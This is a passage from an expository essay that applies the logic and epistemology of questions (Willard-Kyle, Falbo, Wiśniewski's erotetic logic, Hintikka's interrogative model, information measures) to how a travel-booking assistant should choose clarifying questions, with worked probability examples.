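$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9.0$$

The shorter question also makes the assistant overconfident. Half of all users now say "price", but only four-fifths of them mean it:

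$$P(\text{price} \mid \text{“price”}) = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.1} = 0.8$$

An assistant that does not account for users with no priority expects a utility of 10 from the bus after hearing "price", but the actual average is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$.

It wouldn't help for the assistant to take those users into account when it interprets the reply. After "price", the bus has an expected utility of 8, the train 5 and the plane 1.6, so the bus is still the best booking. The assistant would estimate its chances more accurately, but it would have to change the question to do better.

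The loss depends on what users with no priority say. If they say "speed", the expected utility is again 9.0. If they say "carbon", it is 9.5, because they get the train, which suits them best anyway. It is also 9.5 if they ignore the three options and reply "none of those, really". The missing answer lowers expected utility only when the user goes along with the false presupposition and names the wrong priority. Even then, the expected utility is much higher than the 6.3 from booking the train without asking.

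### Should one ask only questions known to have an answer?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask a question without knowing that it is sound. Hintikka (2012), in *Presuppositions and Other Limitations of Inquiry*, describes presuppositions as a crucial limitation on what inquiry can achieve. Willard-Kyle (2023), in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, states the limitation as a rule that one should inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true, complete and direct answer. This rule accompanies the more familiar one that people shouldn't inquire into a question when they already know the answer. By "inquire" Willard-Kyle means wondering about a question, but he uses what people can properly ask aloud as evidence of what they can properly wonder about.

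He gives three arguments for the rule:

- **Some questions seem wrong to ask because they have no true answer**, such as "Why does the sun set in the east?" Others seem wrong even though they have one. Someone who has no idea which of the four inner planets is the largest shouldn't wonder whether it is Earth or Mars. The answer happens to be Earth, but for all this person knows it could be Venus.
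- **It sounds odd to ask a question while denying knowledge of its presupposition**, as in "I don't know whether there is a party, but when is it?"
- **People can show off by asking questions.** A tourist who asks whether the guide means Grover Cleveland's first or second term as president reveals that they know there were two. That would be hard to explain if asking required only ignorance.

In a follow-up, *Ignorance, soundness, and norms of inquiry*, Willard-Kyle (2024) derives a similar requirement from the rule about ignorance. He argues that a person can be ignorant of the answer to a question only if the question has a true answer.

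The planet question is much like "price, speed or carbon?" The assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to the user having one of these priorities, but it doesn't know that the user has one. Willard-Kyle thinks it is wrong to wonder why your lottery ticket lost before you hear the result, even though the probability of a loss is far above 0.9. So the assistant should add the fourth answer, which the calculation also favors. But if guessing were the only alternative, the rule would still forbid the three-way question, even though the calculation gives asking a higher value (9.0) than guessing (6.3). Willard-Kyle could reply that his rule is about when it is proper to wonder, and that there may be practical reasons to break it.

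A more direct objection is that people often find out that a presupposition is false by asking. Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, describes a tourist who asks a stranger where the local coffee shop is and learns that the town banned coffee years ago. The question had no true answer, so the tourist couldn't have known that it had one. Yet it was reasonable to ask, and the reply corrected a false belief. Falbo's cases also count against a related rule that a person's knowledge must evoke the question, meaning that it must guarantee that the question has a true answer without supplying one.

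Willard-Kyle accepts that unsound questions can lead to discoveries. He compares them to other mistakes, which people can learn from but still try to avoid. A defender of the rule could add that the tourist is not to blame for breaking it, because it was reasonable to assume that there was a coffee shop.

Falbo thinks this excuse is inadequate, because some people are aware that they don't know what their question assumes. In one of her cases, a woman notices bruises on her best friend's arms and suspects the friend's boyfriend. She asks "How long has he been doing this to you?" because a blunt question about abuse would make her friend shut down. She doesn't think she knows that the boyfriend is responsible, so she can't be excused for mistakenly thinking she does. Falbo argues that she does nothing wrong. Her example is risky for an assistant to follow, though, because people may go along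 with what a question assumes.

Falbo's own rule is much more permissive. It forbids an inquiry only when it is rational to be sure that the inquiry won't improve one's understanding of the question in any way, so it allows the tourist's question. But it rules out some questions that Willard-Kyle's rule allows, such as earnestly asking a cat whether it is happy, because the cat won't provide the answer even though a true one exists.

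The tourist could have satisfied Willard-Kyle's rule by asking "Is there a coffee shop in town?", which is bound to have a true answer. Falbo replies that this would hardly have been an improvement, because the tourist would learn from either question that there is no coffee shop. Falbo is right about the tourist, because the stranger knows the facts and has no reason to play along. But a user with no travel priority can easily reply "Price", which won't strike anyone as false. If the assistant offers only three buttons, the user can't give a corrective answer.

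So Falbo is right that the knowledge norm fails as a general rule, but the norm is still good advice for writing a list of options. An assistant can rarely know that a user has one of the preferences it has thought of. Adding "no preference" and "something else" to the list gives every user a true answer to choose. Spelling out every alternative is less important in a free-text conversation, where users can object in their own words. There, the assistant can allow for users with no preference by asking "What matters most to you, if anything?"

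## Deriving a useful question from what is already known

Adding "no preference" to a list of options helps ensure that a question has a true answer, but the question may still not be worth asking. For example, "Were you born on a Tuesday?" has a true answer, but knowing it doesn't help in booking a trip. In Wiśniewski's inferential erotetic logic, the premises that lead to a question may all be statements, or they may include another question that the person already wants answered.

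In *An Introduction to Erotetic Search Scenarios*, Wiśniewski (2017) gives a rough test for such inferences, which is to put "so the question arises" before the conclusion and see whether the result is clearly true. If we know that Peter's father is either John or George, "So the question arises: is it John or George?" sounds right. But if we know that Andrew is rich, and that he is happy if he is rich, "So the question arises: is Andrew happy?" sounds wrong, because we already have the answer.

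### Questions that follow from statements

In an ordinary valid argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Questions are neither true nor false, so Wiśniewski instead requires that true premises guarantee a sound question. He states this using multiple-conclusion entailment, the relation written $\Vdash$ in the earlier definition of normal questions. One set of statements multiple-conclusion entails another if, whenever every statement in the first is true, at least one in the second is true. For example, "The user's priority is price or speed" multiple-conclusion entails the pair "the priority is price" and "the priority is speed", although it entails neither of them alone.

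A set of premises $X$ evokes a question $Q$ if

$$X \Vdash dQ \quad \text{and} \quad X \not\models A \text{ for every } A \in dQ$$

where $dQ$ is the set of direct answers and $\not\models$ means "does not entail". In other words, the premises guarantee that some direct answer is true but don't reveal which.

Say the assistant knows that the user's employer pays for either the cheapest ticket or the fastest one. This premise evokes the question "Does your employer pay for the cheapest ticket or the fastest?" If the assistant then finds a travel policy that specifies the cheapest, its premises no longer evoke the question. Premises can evoke a question even if they are false. If the employer now pays only for the greenest ticket, the assistant's outdated information still evokes the question, but neither direct answer is true.

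Evocation doesn't keep questions on topic. A yes-no question always has a true answer, so any premises that leave it open evoke it. For example, a train timetable evokes "Were you born on a Tuesday?" Wiśniewski also defines a narrower relation, generation, which leaves out questions that have a true answer whatever the premises. But that excludes "Is speed your priority?" along with the question about Tuesday. To tell those two apart, the assistant has to consider what it is trying to find out.

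### Questions that follow from other questions

Erotetic implication does this by adding a question to the premises. Let $Q$ be the question someone already wants answered, $X$ the statements they accept, and $Q_1$ a question they might ask next. Given $X$, $Q$ implies $Q_1$ if two conditions hold:

- **Soundness:** if $Q$ is sound and everything in $X$ is true, then $Q_1$ is sound.
- **Usefulness:** each direct answer to $Q_1$, together with $X$, narrows $Q$ down to some but not all of its direct answers.

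In symbols, the conditions are

$$X \cup \{A\} \Vdash dQ_1 \quad \text{for every } A \in dQ$$

$$X \cup \{B\} \Vdash Y \quad \text{for every } B \in dQ_1 \text{ and some non-empty } Y \subsetneq dQ$$

The set $Y$ contains the answers to $Q$ that are left after the reply $B$, and it can be different for each reply.

Wiśniewski's main example starts with the question "Where did Andrew leave for: Paris, London or Moscow?" and three premises:

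1. If Andrew left for one of these cities, he departed in the morning or in the evening.
2. If he departed in the morning, he left for Paris or London.
3. If he departed in the evening, he left for Moscow.

The implied question is "Did Andrew depart in the morning or in the evening?" If he left for one of the three cities, premise 1 guarantees that this question has a true answer. "In the morning" narrows the destinations to Paris and London, and "in the evening" leaves only Moscow. A reply can leave two cities, as "in the morning" does, because the usefulness condition doesn't require it to settle the original question.

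Without the usefulness condition, "Is Andrew a logician?" would imply "Is Andrew married?", because a yes-no question is always sound. "Did Andrew leave for Chicago or New York?" would also imply "Did Andrew leave for the US?", even though the answer "yes" would not rule out either city.

The same method lets the assistant derive "Is speed your priority?" from "What is your priority?" The original question has four direct answers: price, speed, low carbon, and nothing in particular. The assistant needs only the premise that one of these four is true.

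1. "Is speed your priority?" is a yes-no question, so it is sound.
2. "Yes" narrows the four answers to speed.
3. "No", together with the premise, narrows them to price, low carbon and nothing in particular.

Step 3 fails without the premise. A user who cares only about comfort can truthfully say "no", which rules out speed, but none of the other three answers is true either. Wiśniewski (2012), in *Varieties of Erotetic Implication*, therefore distinguishes ruling out an answer from narrowing a question down, which requires a guarantee that one of the remaining answers is true.

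A reply can also narrow a question down without ruling anything out. For example, an assistant may need to find out which of curry, noodles and soup would be fine for dinner tonight. It is already known that curry would be fine if the user's friend is coming, and that noodles or soup would be fine if not. The reply "My friend isn't coming" then guarantees that noodles or soup would be fine, but it doesn't rule out curry. That guarantee is more useful for ordering dinner than ruling out a dish would be.

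The definition can accept an irrelevant question when the assistant already knows part of the answer. If it knows that speed isn't the priority, its premises already narrow the four answers to three. Both replies to "Were you born on a Tuesday?" then meet the usefulness condition, even though neither rules out any of the remaining three. Wiśniewski's strong erotetic implication excludes such questions by requiring each reply to narrow the answers further than the premises alone do.

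A stricter relation, regular erotetic implication, requires every answer to the new question to settle the original one. If Andrew is as old as Peter, "How old is Andrew?" regularly implies "How old is Peter?" But "What is your priority?" doesn't regularly imply "Is speed your priority?", because "no" leaves three possibilities. An assistant restricted to regular implication couldn't ask most questions that narrow down the answer step by step.

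### Planning a series of questions

An erotetic search scenario is a branching plan for answering a principal question. Wiśniewski sums it up as having "no dead ends", because it includes a branch for every direct answer to each question asked along the way, and every path ends in an answer to the principal question.

The booking assistant's principal question is "Which booking would be best for this user?" It knows from the utilities that the plane is best if the priority is speed, the bus is best if it is price, and the train is best otherwise. One scenario is:

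- Ask "Is speed your priority?"
  - If yes, book the plane.
  - If no, ask "Is price your priority?"
    - If yes, book the bus.
    - If no, book the train.

The assistant doesn't need to find out whether a user cares about carbon or has no priority, because the train is best in both cases. Asking about price first would take 1.6 questions on average instead of 1.7, given the probabilities from the trip example. Both orders are valid scenarios, and the definition includes no criterion for preferring the shorter one. In *Automated Generation of Erotetic Search Scenarios*, Chlebowski, Komosinski and Kups (2017) generate scenarios by computer and use several criteria to look for optimal ones.

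Wiśniewski proved that if a scenario's premises are true and its principal question is sound, at least one path through it contains only true statements and sound questions, and ends in a true answer. He calls this the Golden Path Theorem. The guarantee doesn't cover false premises. For example, a user who cares about comfort and hates trains will answer "no" twice and reach the wrong answer, the train.

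Some questions in a scenario are only steps in the reasoning. Wiśniewski (2004), in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction*, contrasts this with Hintikka's model of inquiry, in which questions don't serve as premises for further questions. Suppose the original question is "Is the hotel both quiet and central?" Going straight from there to "Is the hotel quiet?" fails the usefulness condition, because "yes" leaves both answers to the original question open. Wiśniewski solves this by adding an intermediate question, "Is the hotel quiet, and is it central?", whose four direct answers cover every combination. The original question implies the intermediate one, which nobody has to ask aloud, and the intermediate one implies "Is the hotel quiet?"

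### Scenarios in dialogue

Łupkowski's *Cooperative answering and Inferential Erotetic Logic* uses scenarios to make databases more helpful. In its example, a local user is a registered user who lives in a certain town. When asked whether someone is a local user, the system first checks whether the person is registered, and it checks the town only if they are. If the answer is negative, the system can explain which check failed. If the person's town is missing from the records, it can report that the answer is unknown but that the person is registered. An assistant could do something similar when a user replies "I don't know", for which a standard scenario has no branch.

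Łupkowski and Leszczyńska-Jasion (2015), in *Generating Cooperative Question-Responses by Means of Erotetic Search Scenarios*, extend this to replies that are themselves questions, which people often give. In one recorded conversation, someone answered "Do you want to buy them?" with "How much are they?", because the decision depended on the price. Their program looks for a user's question among its stored scenarios. If it is a principal question, the program lists the questions it depends on and offers to explain the connection. If it is further down in a scenario, the program identifies the larger question it bears on and asks whether the user wants to pursue that. Both papers demonstrate their methods on toy databases of three or four people, so they show that the mechanism works but not that users benefit from it.

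Scenarios can also model a questioner who keeps the principal question private. Urbański and Łupkowski (2010), in *Erotetic Search Scenarios*, apply them to an interrogator with a hidden agenda. Łupkowski (2011), in *A Formal Approach to Exploring the Interrogator's Perspective in the Turing Test*, uses them to model someone who asks questions to tell a machine from a person. The booking assistant's principal question is also hidden, so a user who sees only "Is speed your priority?" may not realize that answering "yes" will lead the assistant to buy a plane ticket.

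### When one ought to take up a question

Erotetic implication only determines which questions someone may derive. In *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic*, Whitcomb and Millson (2024) use the logic to formulate norms for which questions someone should derive. Like Willard-Kyle, they write about wondering, not about asking aloud.

Whitcomb and Millson start from the norm that it is irrational to wonder about a question your knowledge doesn't evoke. They use it to show that the logic can reproduce rules epistemologists had reached independently. They don't defend the norm itself, which Falbo's tourist example already puts in doubt.

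Norms of this kind only require people to stop wondering, but Whitcomb and Millson also want norms that require people to start. They imagine a man who wonders who wrote the *Republic* and knows that the same person wrote the *Meno*, but has no interest in who wrote the *Meno*. He seems irrational, and he could fix this by wondering about that too.

Their resolution norm explains why. It is irrational to wonder about one question but not a second when, given what you know, the second resolves the first. The second question resolves the first if the first regularly implies it and your knowledge doesn't already answer it. Suppose an assistant is trying to determine which seat to book and knows that the user always wants the same seat as last time. By the same norm, it should also try to find out where the user sat last time. It may find the answer in an old booking without asking anyone.

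The resolution norm demands too much in two kinds of case:

- **Half-settled questions.** A teacher wonders whether a student named James may visit her office. He may if he is vaccinated or has an exemption, so the norm tells her to wonder whether he is vaccinated and whether he is exempt. If she then learns that he isn't exempt, the norm still tells her to wonder about both.
- **Irrelevant additions.** Anyone who answers "Who wrote the *Republic*, and what is the 104th digit in the phone book?" has also answered "Who wrote the *Republic*?" So the norm requires people who wonder about Plato's book to wonder about the phone book as well.

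Whitcomb and Millson exclude the half-settled questions by applying the norm only when your knowledge hasn't ruled out any direct answer to the question you would take up. To remove most irrelevant additions, they also require that no logically weaker version of that question would serve the same purpose. "Who wrote the *Meno*?" passes, but the question about the phone book doesn't. They admit that some artificial cases remain, such as a question with an already known fact added to one of its answers.

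These norms cover only questions whose every answer settles the original. Whitcomb and Millson show that the obvious way to include questions that merely help, replacing resolution with ordinary erotetic implication, leads to absurd results. Someone who wonders whether it is raining would have to wonder what all the facts are, because any complete answer to that includes the weather. Someone who wonders what all the facts are would have to wonder whether the number of grains of sand is even, because either answer narrows down the facts. To comply, a person would have to wonder about nothing at all (a "dullard") or about endless trivia (an "inquiry-pump").

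The trouble probably arises because erotetic implication isn't transitive. One question can imply a second, and the second a third, without the first implying the third. Whitcomb and Millson prove that resolution and its two narrower versions are transitive, and they conjecture that norms based on them avoid the dilemma. An assistant can therefore use erotetic implication to generate candidate questions, but it shouldn't assume it has to pursue them all.

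### Must every answer help?

The usefulness condition also excludes some good questions, such as "Did you take the bus last time?" People who took the bus are more likely to care about price, but some took it because they were in a hurry and had no other option, and some people who care about price got a lift. Neither "yes" nor "no" rules out any priority, so "What is your priority?" doesn't imply this question.

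Yet the reply could change the booking. Say the probability of having taken the bus last time is 0.8 for users whose priority is price, 0.1 for speed, 0.4 for low carbon and 0.4 for no priority. By Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, "yes" gives

$$P(\text{price} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.4} \approx 0.68$$

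The bus then has an expected utility of about 7.8 and the train about 5.9, so the assistant should switch from the train to the bus. After "no", it should stay with the train.

The question "Is it true that you have no particular priority?" passes the logical test, because "yes" leaves one of the four answers and "no" leaves the other three. But the assistant should book the train either way, since even after "no" the train beats the bus, about 6.4 to 5.8. So a question can pass the test without helping the decision, and one that fails the test can still help.

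With a stronger premise, such as "Users take the bus if and only if their priority is price," either reply to the bus question would narrow down the possible priorities. But that premise is false, so the assistant would lose the guarantee that makes the logic attractive, and it would be certain of a conclusion that the evidence only makes likely.

Another approach is to weaken the usefulness condition. Wiśniewski considers requiring only that some reply narrows the question down, but he finds this too general to capture which inferences are intuitively valid. He also defines eliminative erotetic implication, which keeps the soundness condition and requires at least one reply to rule out at least one direct answer. A question can therefore qualify even if only one of its replies rules anything out. For example, if nobody whose priority is speed ever takes the bus, "yes, I took the bus" rules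 out speed, so the question qualifies even though "no" rules out nothing. With the probabilities above, the question still doesn't qualify, because 10% of users whose priority is speed did take the bus.

The eliminative version also allows some very poor questions. "Is speed your priority, and were you born on a Tuesday?" qualifies because "yes" would identify the person's priority. But if people are equally likely to be born on any day, the probability of "yes" is only about 0.04, and "no" leaves all four priorities open.

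*A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for Defeasible Erotetic Inferences* (Millson, 2018) weakens the logic differently, by letting new information cancel an inference. Millson reads a valid inference as a transfer of entitlement, so anyone entitled to assert the premises is entitled to ask the question. Each inference comes with a list of defeaters, which are statements that would remove the entitlement. In the ticket example, the travel policy is a defeater for the question about what the employer pays for. An assistant needs rules like these to avoid asking for something it has just learned. But the rules cover only information that answers the question, not information that makes one answer more likely, such as a past bus trip.

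Whitcomb and Millson mention that probabilistic relations might usefully replace entailment in the logic, though they don't develop the idea. The simplest version would count a reply as useful if it changed the probability of at least one direct answer. The bus question would then qualify, but so would "What is your favorite color?" if color preference correlated even slightly with travel priorities. The rule would have to specify how large a change justifies asking a question, which depends on what the assistant might do differently.

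Search scenarios need a similar standard, because a chain of implications can allow questions that a single step excludes. "What is your priority?" implies "What is your priority, and did you take the bus last time?", since every answer to the combined question also gives the priority. The combined question implies "Did you take the bus last time?", since either reply removes half of its answers. Wiśniewski's definition therefore allows the bus question in a scenario. The same two steps work for "Were you born on a Tuesday?", so a valid scenario can still waste the user's time with irrelevant questions.

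## Inquiry as a game of questions and deductions

Hintikka's interrogative model of inquiry treats questioning as a game, and so distinguishes the moves the rules allow from the moves that are likely to win.

### The rules of the game

The players are the Inquirer and Nature. The Inquirer starts with some premises and a principal question, and tries to derive an answer. Nature is any source of information, such as an experiment, a witness or a database. At each turn, the Inquirer can either deduce something from the premises or ask Nature a smaller question. If an answer is available, it becomes a new premise.

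In *Socratic Epistemology*, Hintikka traces the difference between questions and deductions to Aristotle, who wanted to win the questioning games practiced in Plato's Academy. Aristotle noticed that he could predict some replies because the opponent's earlier replies logically implied them. A questioner can deduce such a reply instead of asking for it. For example, if a user has said they can't leave before noon, an assistant can rule out a 9 a.m. train without asking.

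The Inquirer may ask a question only after establishing its presupposition. Hamami, in *An Inquisitive Formalization of Interrogative Inquiry*, gives Hintikka's condition for a question with possible answers $\gamma_1, \ldots, \gamma_k$:

$$K(\gamma_1 \lor \ldots \lor \gamma_k)$$

Here $K$ means "the Inquirer knows that" and $\lor$ means "or". The question's desideratum is the state of knowledge the Inquirer wants to reach by asking:

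$$K\gamma_1 \lor \ldots \lor K\gamma_k$$

The two formulas differ only in the position of $K$. Before asking, the assistant knows that the user's priority is one of the four on its list. Afterwards, it should know which one.

A true reply doesn't always have this effect. If the assistant asks who is paying for a trip and finds the name "Meridian", it has learned little unless it knows who Meridian is. The conclusiveness condition specifies what the Inquirer must know, or must learn, for a reply to settle the question. For a "who" question answered with a name $b$, the condition is

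$$\exists x\, K(b = x)$$

which means that there is someone whom the Inquirer knows to be $b$. Hintikka extends the idea to experiments. A scientist who asks how one quantity depends on another gets a curve, but doesn't have a full answer until they know which mathematical function it represents. An assistant is in a similar position when a user rates twenty past trips. It has the ratings, but still has to work out what trade-off between price and time they express.

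### A short game

Suppose an assistant is booking a trip and can search the user's calendar, email and contacts, which contain only true information. They play the part of Nature. The principal question is "What is the user's priority?", and the assistant has four premises:

1. The priority is price, speed, low carbon or nothing in particular.
2. If the trip is for work, somebody else is paying for the user.
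3. If a client is paying, the priority is speed.
4. If the employer is paying, the priority is low carbon.

| Move | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask "What is the user's priority?" | No answer available | Legal, because premise 1 establishes the presupposition |
| 2. Ask "Is the trip for work?" | Yes, according to the calendar | Legal at any time, because "yes" or "no" must be true |
| 3. Deduce | Somebody else is paying | Follows from move 2 and premise 2 |
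| 4. Ask "Who is paying for the user?" | "Meridian", according to an email | Legal only after move 3, and not yet conclusive |
| 5. Ask "Is Meridian a client?" | Yes, according to the contacts | Meets the conclusiveness condition for move 4 |
| 6. Deduce | The priority is speed | Follows from moves 4 and 5 and premise 3, and reaches the desideratum |

The assistant can now book the plane.

### Legal moves and good moves

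Hintikka distinguishes definitory rules, which specify the legal moves in a game, from strategic rules, which are principles for playing well. Someone who knows only how the chess pieces move can play legally but still lose every game. Hintikka thinks logic textbooks have the same limitation, because their "rules of inference" specify which conclusions a person can draw from a set of premises without making a mistake, but not which ones are worth drawing.

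The assistant's game was legal but slow. It could have asked "Is Meridian paying?" and "Is Meridian a client?", then deduced the priority. Both questions were legal from the start because they are yes-no questions, but the assistant would have had to think of Meridian before it could ask them.

The yes-no theorem has the same weakness. It states that any conclusion an Inquirer can reach by questioning can be reached with yes-no questions alone. Hamami proves a version of it by taking a successful inquiry and replacing each question with a yes-no question about the answer it received. The proof shows that a series of yes-no questions exists, but constructing it this way requires already knowing the answers.

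Hintikka also argues that players should judge whole strategies before individual moves. In the example, "Is the trip for work?" didn't rule out any priority, so judged on its own it would fail Wiśniewski's usefulness condition. It helped only because the reply made it legal to ask who was paying, and the answer to that question mattered.

### When the source is a person

A user is a less convenient source than a calendar and may not know who is paying, perhaps because a colleague arranged the trip. *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry and Inquiry Learning* (Genot and Gulz, 2016) describes a game in which Nature can give only certain answers and the Inquirer doesn't know which ones. An Inquirer who gets no answer can look for an equivalent question that the source might be able to answer, such as which company's name is on the invitation. The Inquirer can also reason by cases. Under the premises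 above, the assistant should book the plane if a client is paying and the train if the employer is, so it still needs an answer. If both cases had led to the train, it could have stopped asking.

Hamami adapts the model to conversation by giving each participant a set of worlds that their information leaves open. People can answer only with what their information supports, so they may give a partial answer or none. Their combined information may still settle the question. Suppose one colleague knows that a client is free only on Thursday or Friday, and another knows that the meeting room is free only on Friday or Saturday. Neither knows which day will work, but together their information leaves only Friday. Hamami proves that an inquirer can settle a question by asking the participants exactly when the combined information of everyone in the conversation, including the inquirer, settles it.

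An inquirer can ask sensible questions and still not find the answer. In one of Hamami's examples, an inquirer wants to know whether a statement $r$ is true, and learns from one of three people that $r$ is true if $p$ is true and $q$ is false. The inquirer then asks one of the others about $p$ and the last about $q$, but neither knows. A different series of questions to the same people succeeds, because one of them reveals that $p$ or $r$ is true, and another can then work out that $r$ is true.

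People also vary in how much they are willing to reveal. Suppose a user's priority is price and the assistant offers the four usual options. A forthcoming user says "price", but one who reveals as little as possible might say "not low carbon". That reply rules out only one option, so the assistant would need three like it to reach the answer. A yes-no question prevents this problem. Hamami proves that people with the same information will give equivalent replies to such a question, however forthcoming they are.

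The proof doesn't cover outright refusal. In Hamami's model, people who have no answer give an empty reply that leaves the conversation unchanged. Treating refusals the same way would be the simplest extension, but an assistant that did so would probably miss information. For example, "I'd rather not say" is a revealing reply to "Is money tight at the moment?"

Hamami also assumes that everyone's information is true, whereas real users make mistakes. *On the Logic of Interrogative Inquiry* (1988) lets Nature give a false answer when no true one is available. A user with no travel priority who says "price" to be helpful does much the same. Hintikka handles doubtful answers by "bracketing" them, or setting them aside temporarily. The Inquirer must also bracket everything that depends on them, but can reinstate it all if later evidence supports the original answer.

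Suppose the assistant asks the user who is paying for a work trip and the user replies, "Nobody, I'm self-employed." This contradicts the assistant's deduction that somebody else is paying. The assistant could restore consistency by bracketing either the reply or premise 2, which it used in the deduction. It should obviously bracket premise 2, because the user knows more about their own job than the assistant does. But no definitory rule requires that choice, since Hintikka counts decisions about bracketing as part of strategy.

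*The game of Inquiry* (Genot, 2009) uses the model to describe how people revise their beliefs, and extends it to several sources of answers. An assistant needs something like this when the user's calendar conflicts with what the user says. According to Genot and Gulz, the model's default policy is to treat answers as true for as long as possible. The Inquirer reconsiders if an answer contradicts expectations, if sources conflict, or if an action based on the answers fails. This policy avoids a lot of checking, but an assistant shouldn't wait for a failure before doubting an answer if the failure would be hard to undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city.

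People may also answer a question they weren't asked. Stevens, Benz and colleagues (2015), in *A Strategic Reasoning Model for Generating Alternative Answers*, study replies that don't address the yes-no question asked but may serve the purpose behind it. In *Preferred outcomes & implicit questioning strategies*, Stevens discusses someone who asks whether Bob's Market sells turnips. The reply "Bob's Market has a terrible selection of produce" suggests the answer is no. Learning that another shop, Freshtown, sells turnips doesn't suggest either answer, but it is just as useful to someone who wants turnips.

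Similarly, a user might answer "Is the trip for work?" with "I have to be there by nine." Hamami's definition doesn't count this reply as an answer, because the reply isn't made up of the question's alternatives. An assistant that applied the definition strictly would repeat its question, even though the user had just told it something more useful. It should instead add the reply to its premises and check whether it still needs to ask.

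### Questions that inform before anyone answers

To give such a reply, the user has to guess why the assistant is asking. Genot and Jacot (2012), in *How Can Questions Be Informative Before They Are Answered?*, argue that a question can reduce a listener's uncertainty by revealing something about the asker. They focus on yes-no questions, where the argument is easiest to see. A listener who hears "Is the trip for work?" learns something about the asker's strategy and can use it to infer the asker's goal. The question contains no information about whether the trip is for work, since the asker can ask it in either case.

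Genot and Gulz discuss a similar case from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone has stolen a racehorse and its trainer is dead. Inspector Gregory suspects a man named Simpson, whom the watchdog had chased away from the stables earlier that evening. Holmes draws Gregory's attention to "the curious incident of the dog in the night-time". Gregory objects that the dog did nothing, and Holmes replies that this was the curious incident.

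Gregory already knew that the dog was quiet, so he learns only that Holmes considers the silence important. He can then infer that the dog would have barked at Simpson, so the thief was probably someone it knew. Genot and Gulz describe Holmes as subtly manipulating Gregory's "range of attention", Hintikka's term for the yes-no questions an inquirer is considering.

Genot and Jacot add that game theory's standard representations of information can't always capture the uncertainty that such inferences remove. Gregory's case suggests one reason. He hadn't thought about the dog's silence at all, so he hadn't assigned any probability, even a low one, to its being important.

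An assistant can benefit from the same effect. A user who hears "Is the trip for work?" may realize that it matters who is paying and reply, "Yes, and the client is paying, so get me there fast." That reply would replace most of the moves in the earlier game, though a user can also misjudge the purpose of a question.

### Does the model help anyone choose a question?

Someone could know every rule of this game and still not know what to ask. Hendricks, reviewing *Socratic Epistemology*, writes that the standard rules reveal "little to nothing" about what to do. Hintikka agrees that inquiry also needs strategic rules, and holds that philosophers can formulate them as precisely as the standard ones.

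The best evidence for this is a result called the strategy theorem. Genot and Gulz explain the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

1. If a series of questions leads to a conclusion, the conclusion also follows by ordinary deduction from the premises together with the answers.
2. The shortest deduction considers as few separate cases, and introduces as few placeholder names, as possible.
3. Questions can remove the need for both. Given "A or B", someone who can only deduce has to work through each case, but an Inquirer can ask which is true. Given "somebody is paying", someone who can only deduce has to call the payer $x$ and carry on, but an Inquirer can ask who it is.

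In what Hintikka calls pure discovery, the Inquirer can treat all answers as true, and choosing the best question is essentially the same as choosing the best premise to reason from. An assistant should therefore first sketch the argument that would settle the booking, then ask for the missing premises.

The advice has limits even in pure discovery. Genot and Gulz point out that no general mechanical method can choose questions this way, because no procedure can always detect that a conclusion doesn't follow from a set of premises. This shouldn't be a problem for a booking assistant with a short list of preference states, since it can check them all. A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't explain how Holmes thought to ask about the dog. His question didn't follow from anything particular in his premises, so we can use the theorem to reconstruct his reasoning afterwards, but he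 couldn't have used it to find the question.

Hamami proposes studying strategies as algorithms. One of them, the scan algorithm, goes through the possibilities and asks each person whether each one is the actual situation. With $n$ people and $m$ possibilities that the inquirer's own information leaves open, it settles everything that questioning can settle in at most

$$nm + 1$$

steps, where the extra step is for the inquirer to share that information. For one user and four preference states, that is five steps. But ten independent yes-no facts about a user produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities, and the limit rises to 1,025 steps.

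Asking about the ten facts separately would take only ten questions, but it could miss partial knowledge. A user might know that they will need either a late checkout or somewhere to leave a suitcase, but not which. Another of Hamami's algorithms offers every possibility at once and needs at most $n + 1$ steps if people reveal all the relevant information they have. In the example, it would take two steps, but the user would have to read a list of 1,024 options. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of the user's effort.

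*Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) uses game theory to choose a language model's questions in an adversarial version of Twenty Questions, where worst-case performance matters.

The objection is therefore right about the definitory rules but too harsh on the model as a whole. Hintikka's framework gives an assistant a way to find relevant questions and a reason to plan several moves ahead. It helps much less with choosing between two relevant questions when the answers are uncertain and some mistakes are worse than others. Hintikka says that evaluating a step in an inquiry requires knowing what other replies the source might have given and how probable each was. The rules of the game don't supply those probabilities, or the utilities an assistant would need to compare a wrong booking with the trouble of answering one more question.

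## Measuring the worth of a question

An assistant with probabilities and utilities can calculate how much a question is worth before asking it. Van Rooij does this for questions treated as partitions and compares two measures. Expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty, and the value of information is the average amount by which it improves a decision. The two measures often rank questions differently, and an assistant that has to book a trip should normally use the value of information.

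### Counting bits

An unlikely answer is more informative than a likely one. Van Rooij follows Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, who in 1953 measured the information in an answer $q$ as

$$\text{inf}(q) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(q)}$$

The unit is the bit. An answer with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one that was already certain carries none. The entropy of a question $Q$ is the average information in its answers:

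$$E(Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} P(q) \log_2 \frac{1}{P(q)}$$

With the probabilities from the trip example, the entropy of "What is your priority?" is

$$0.4 \times 1.32 + 0.3 \times 1.74 + 0.2 \times 2.32 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 1.85 \text{ bits}$$

Four equally likely answers would give 2 bits, the most that any question with four answers can have.

Often the assistant asks one question in order to learn about something else. Let $H$ be the partition it wants to know about, and let $E_q(H)$ be the entropy of $H$ after the answer $q$. The expected information gain is the entropy of $H$ now minus its average entropy after an answer:

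$$EIG_H(Q) = E(H) - \sum_{q \in Q} P(q)\,E_q(H)$$

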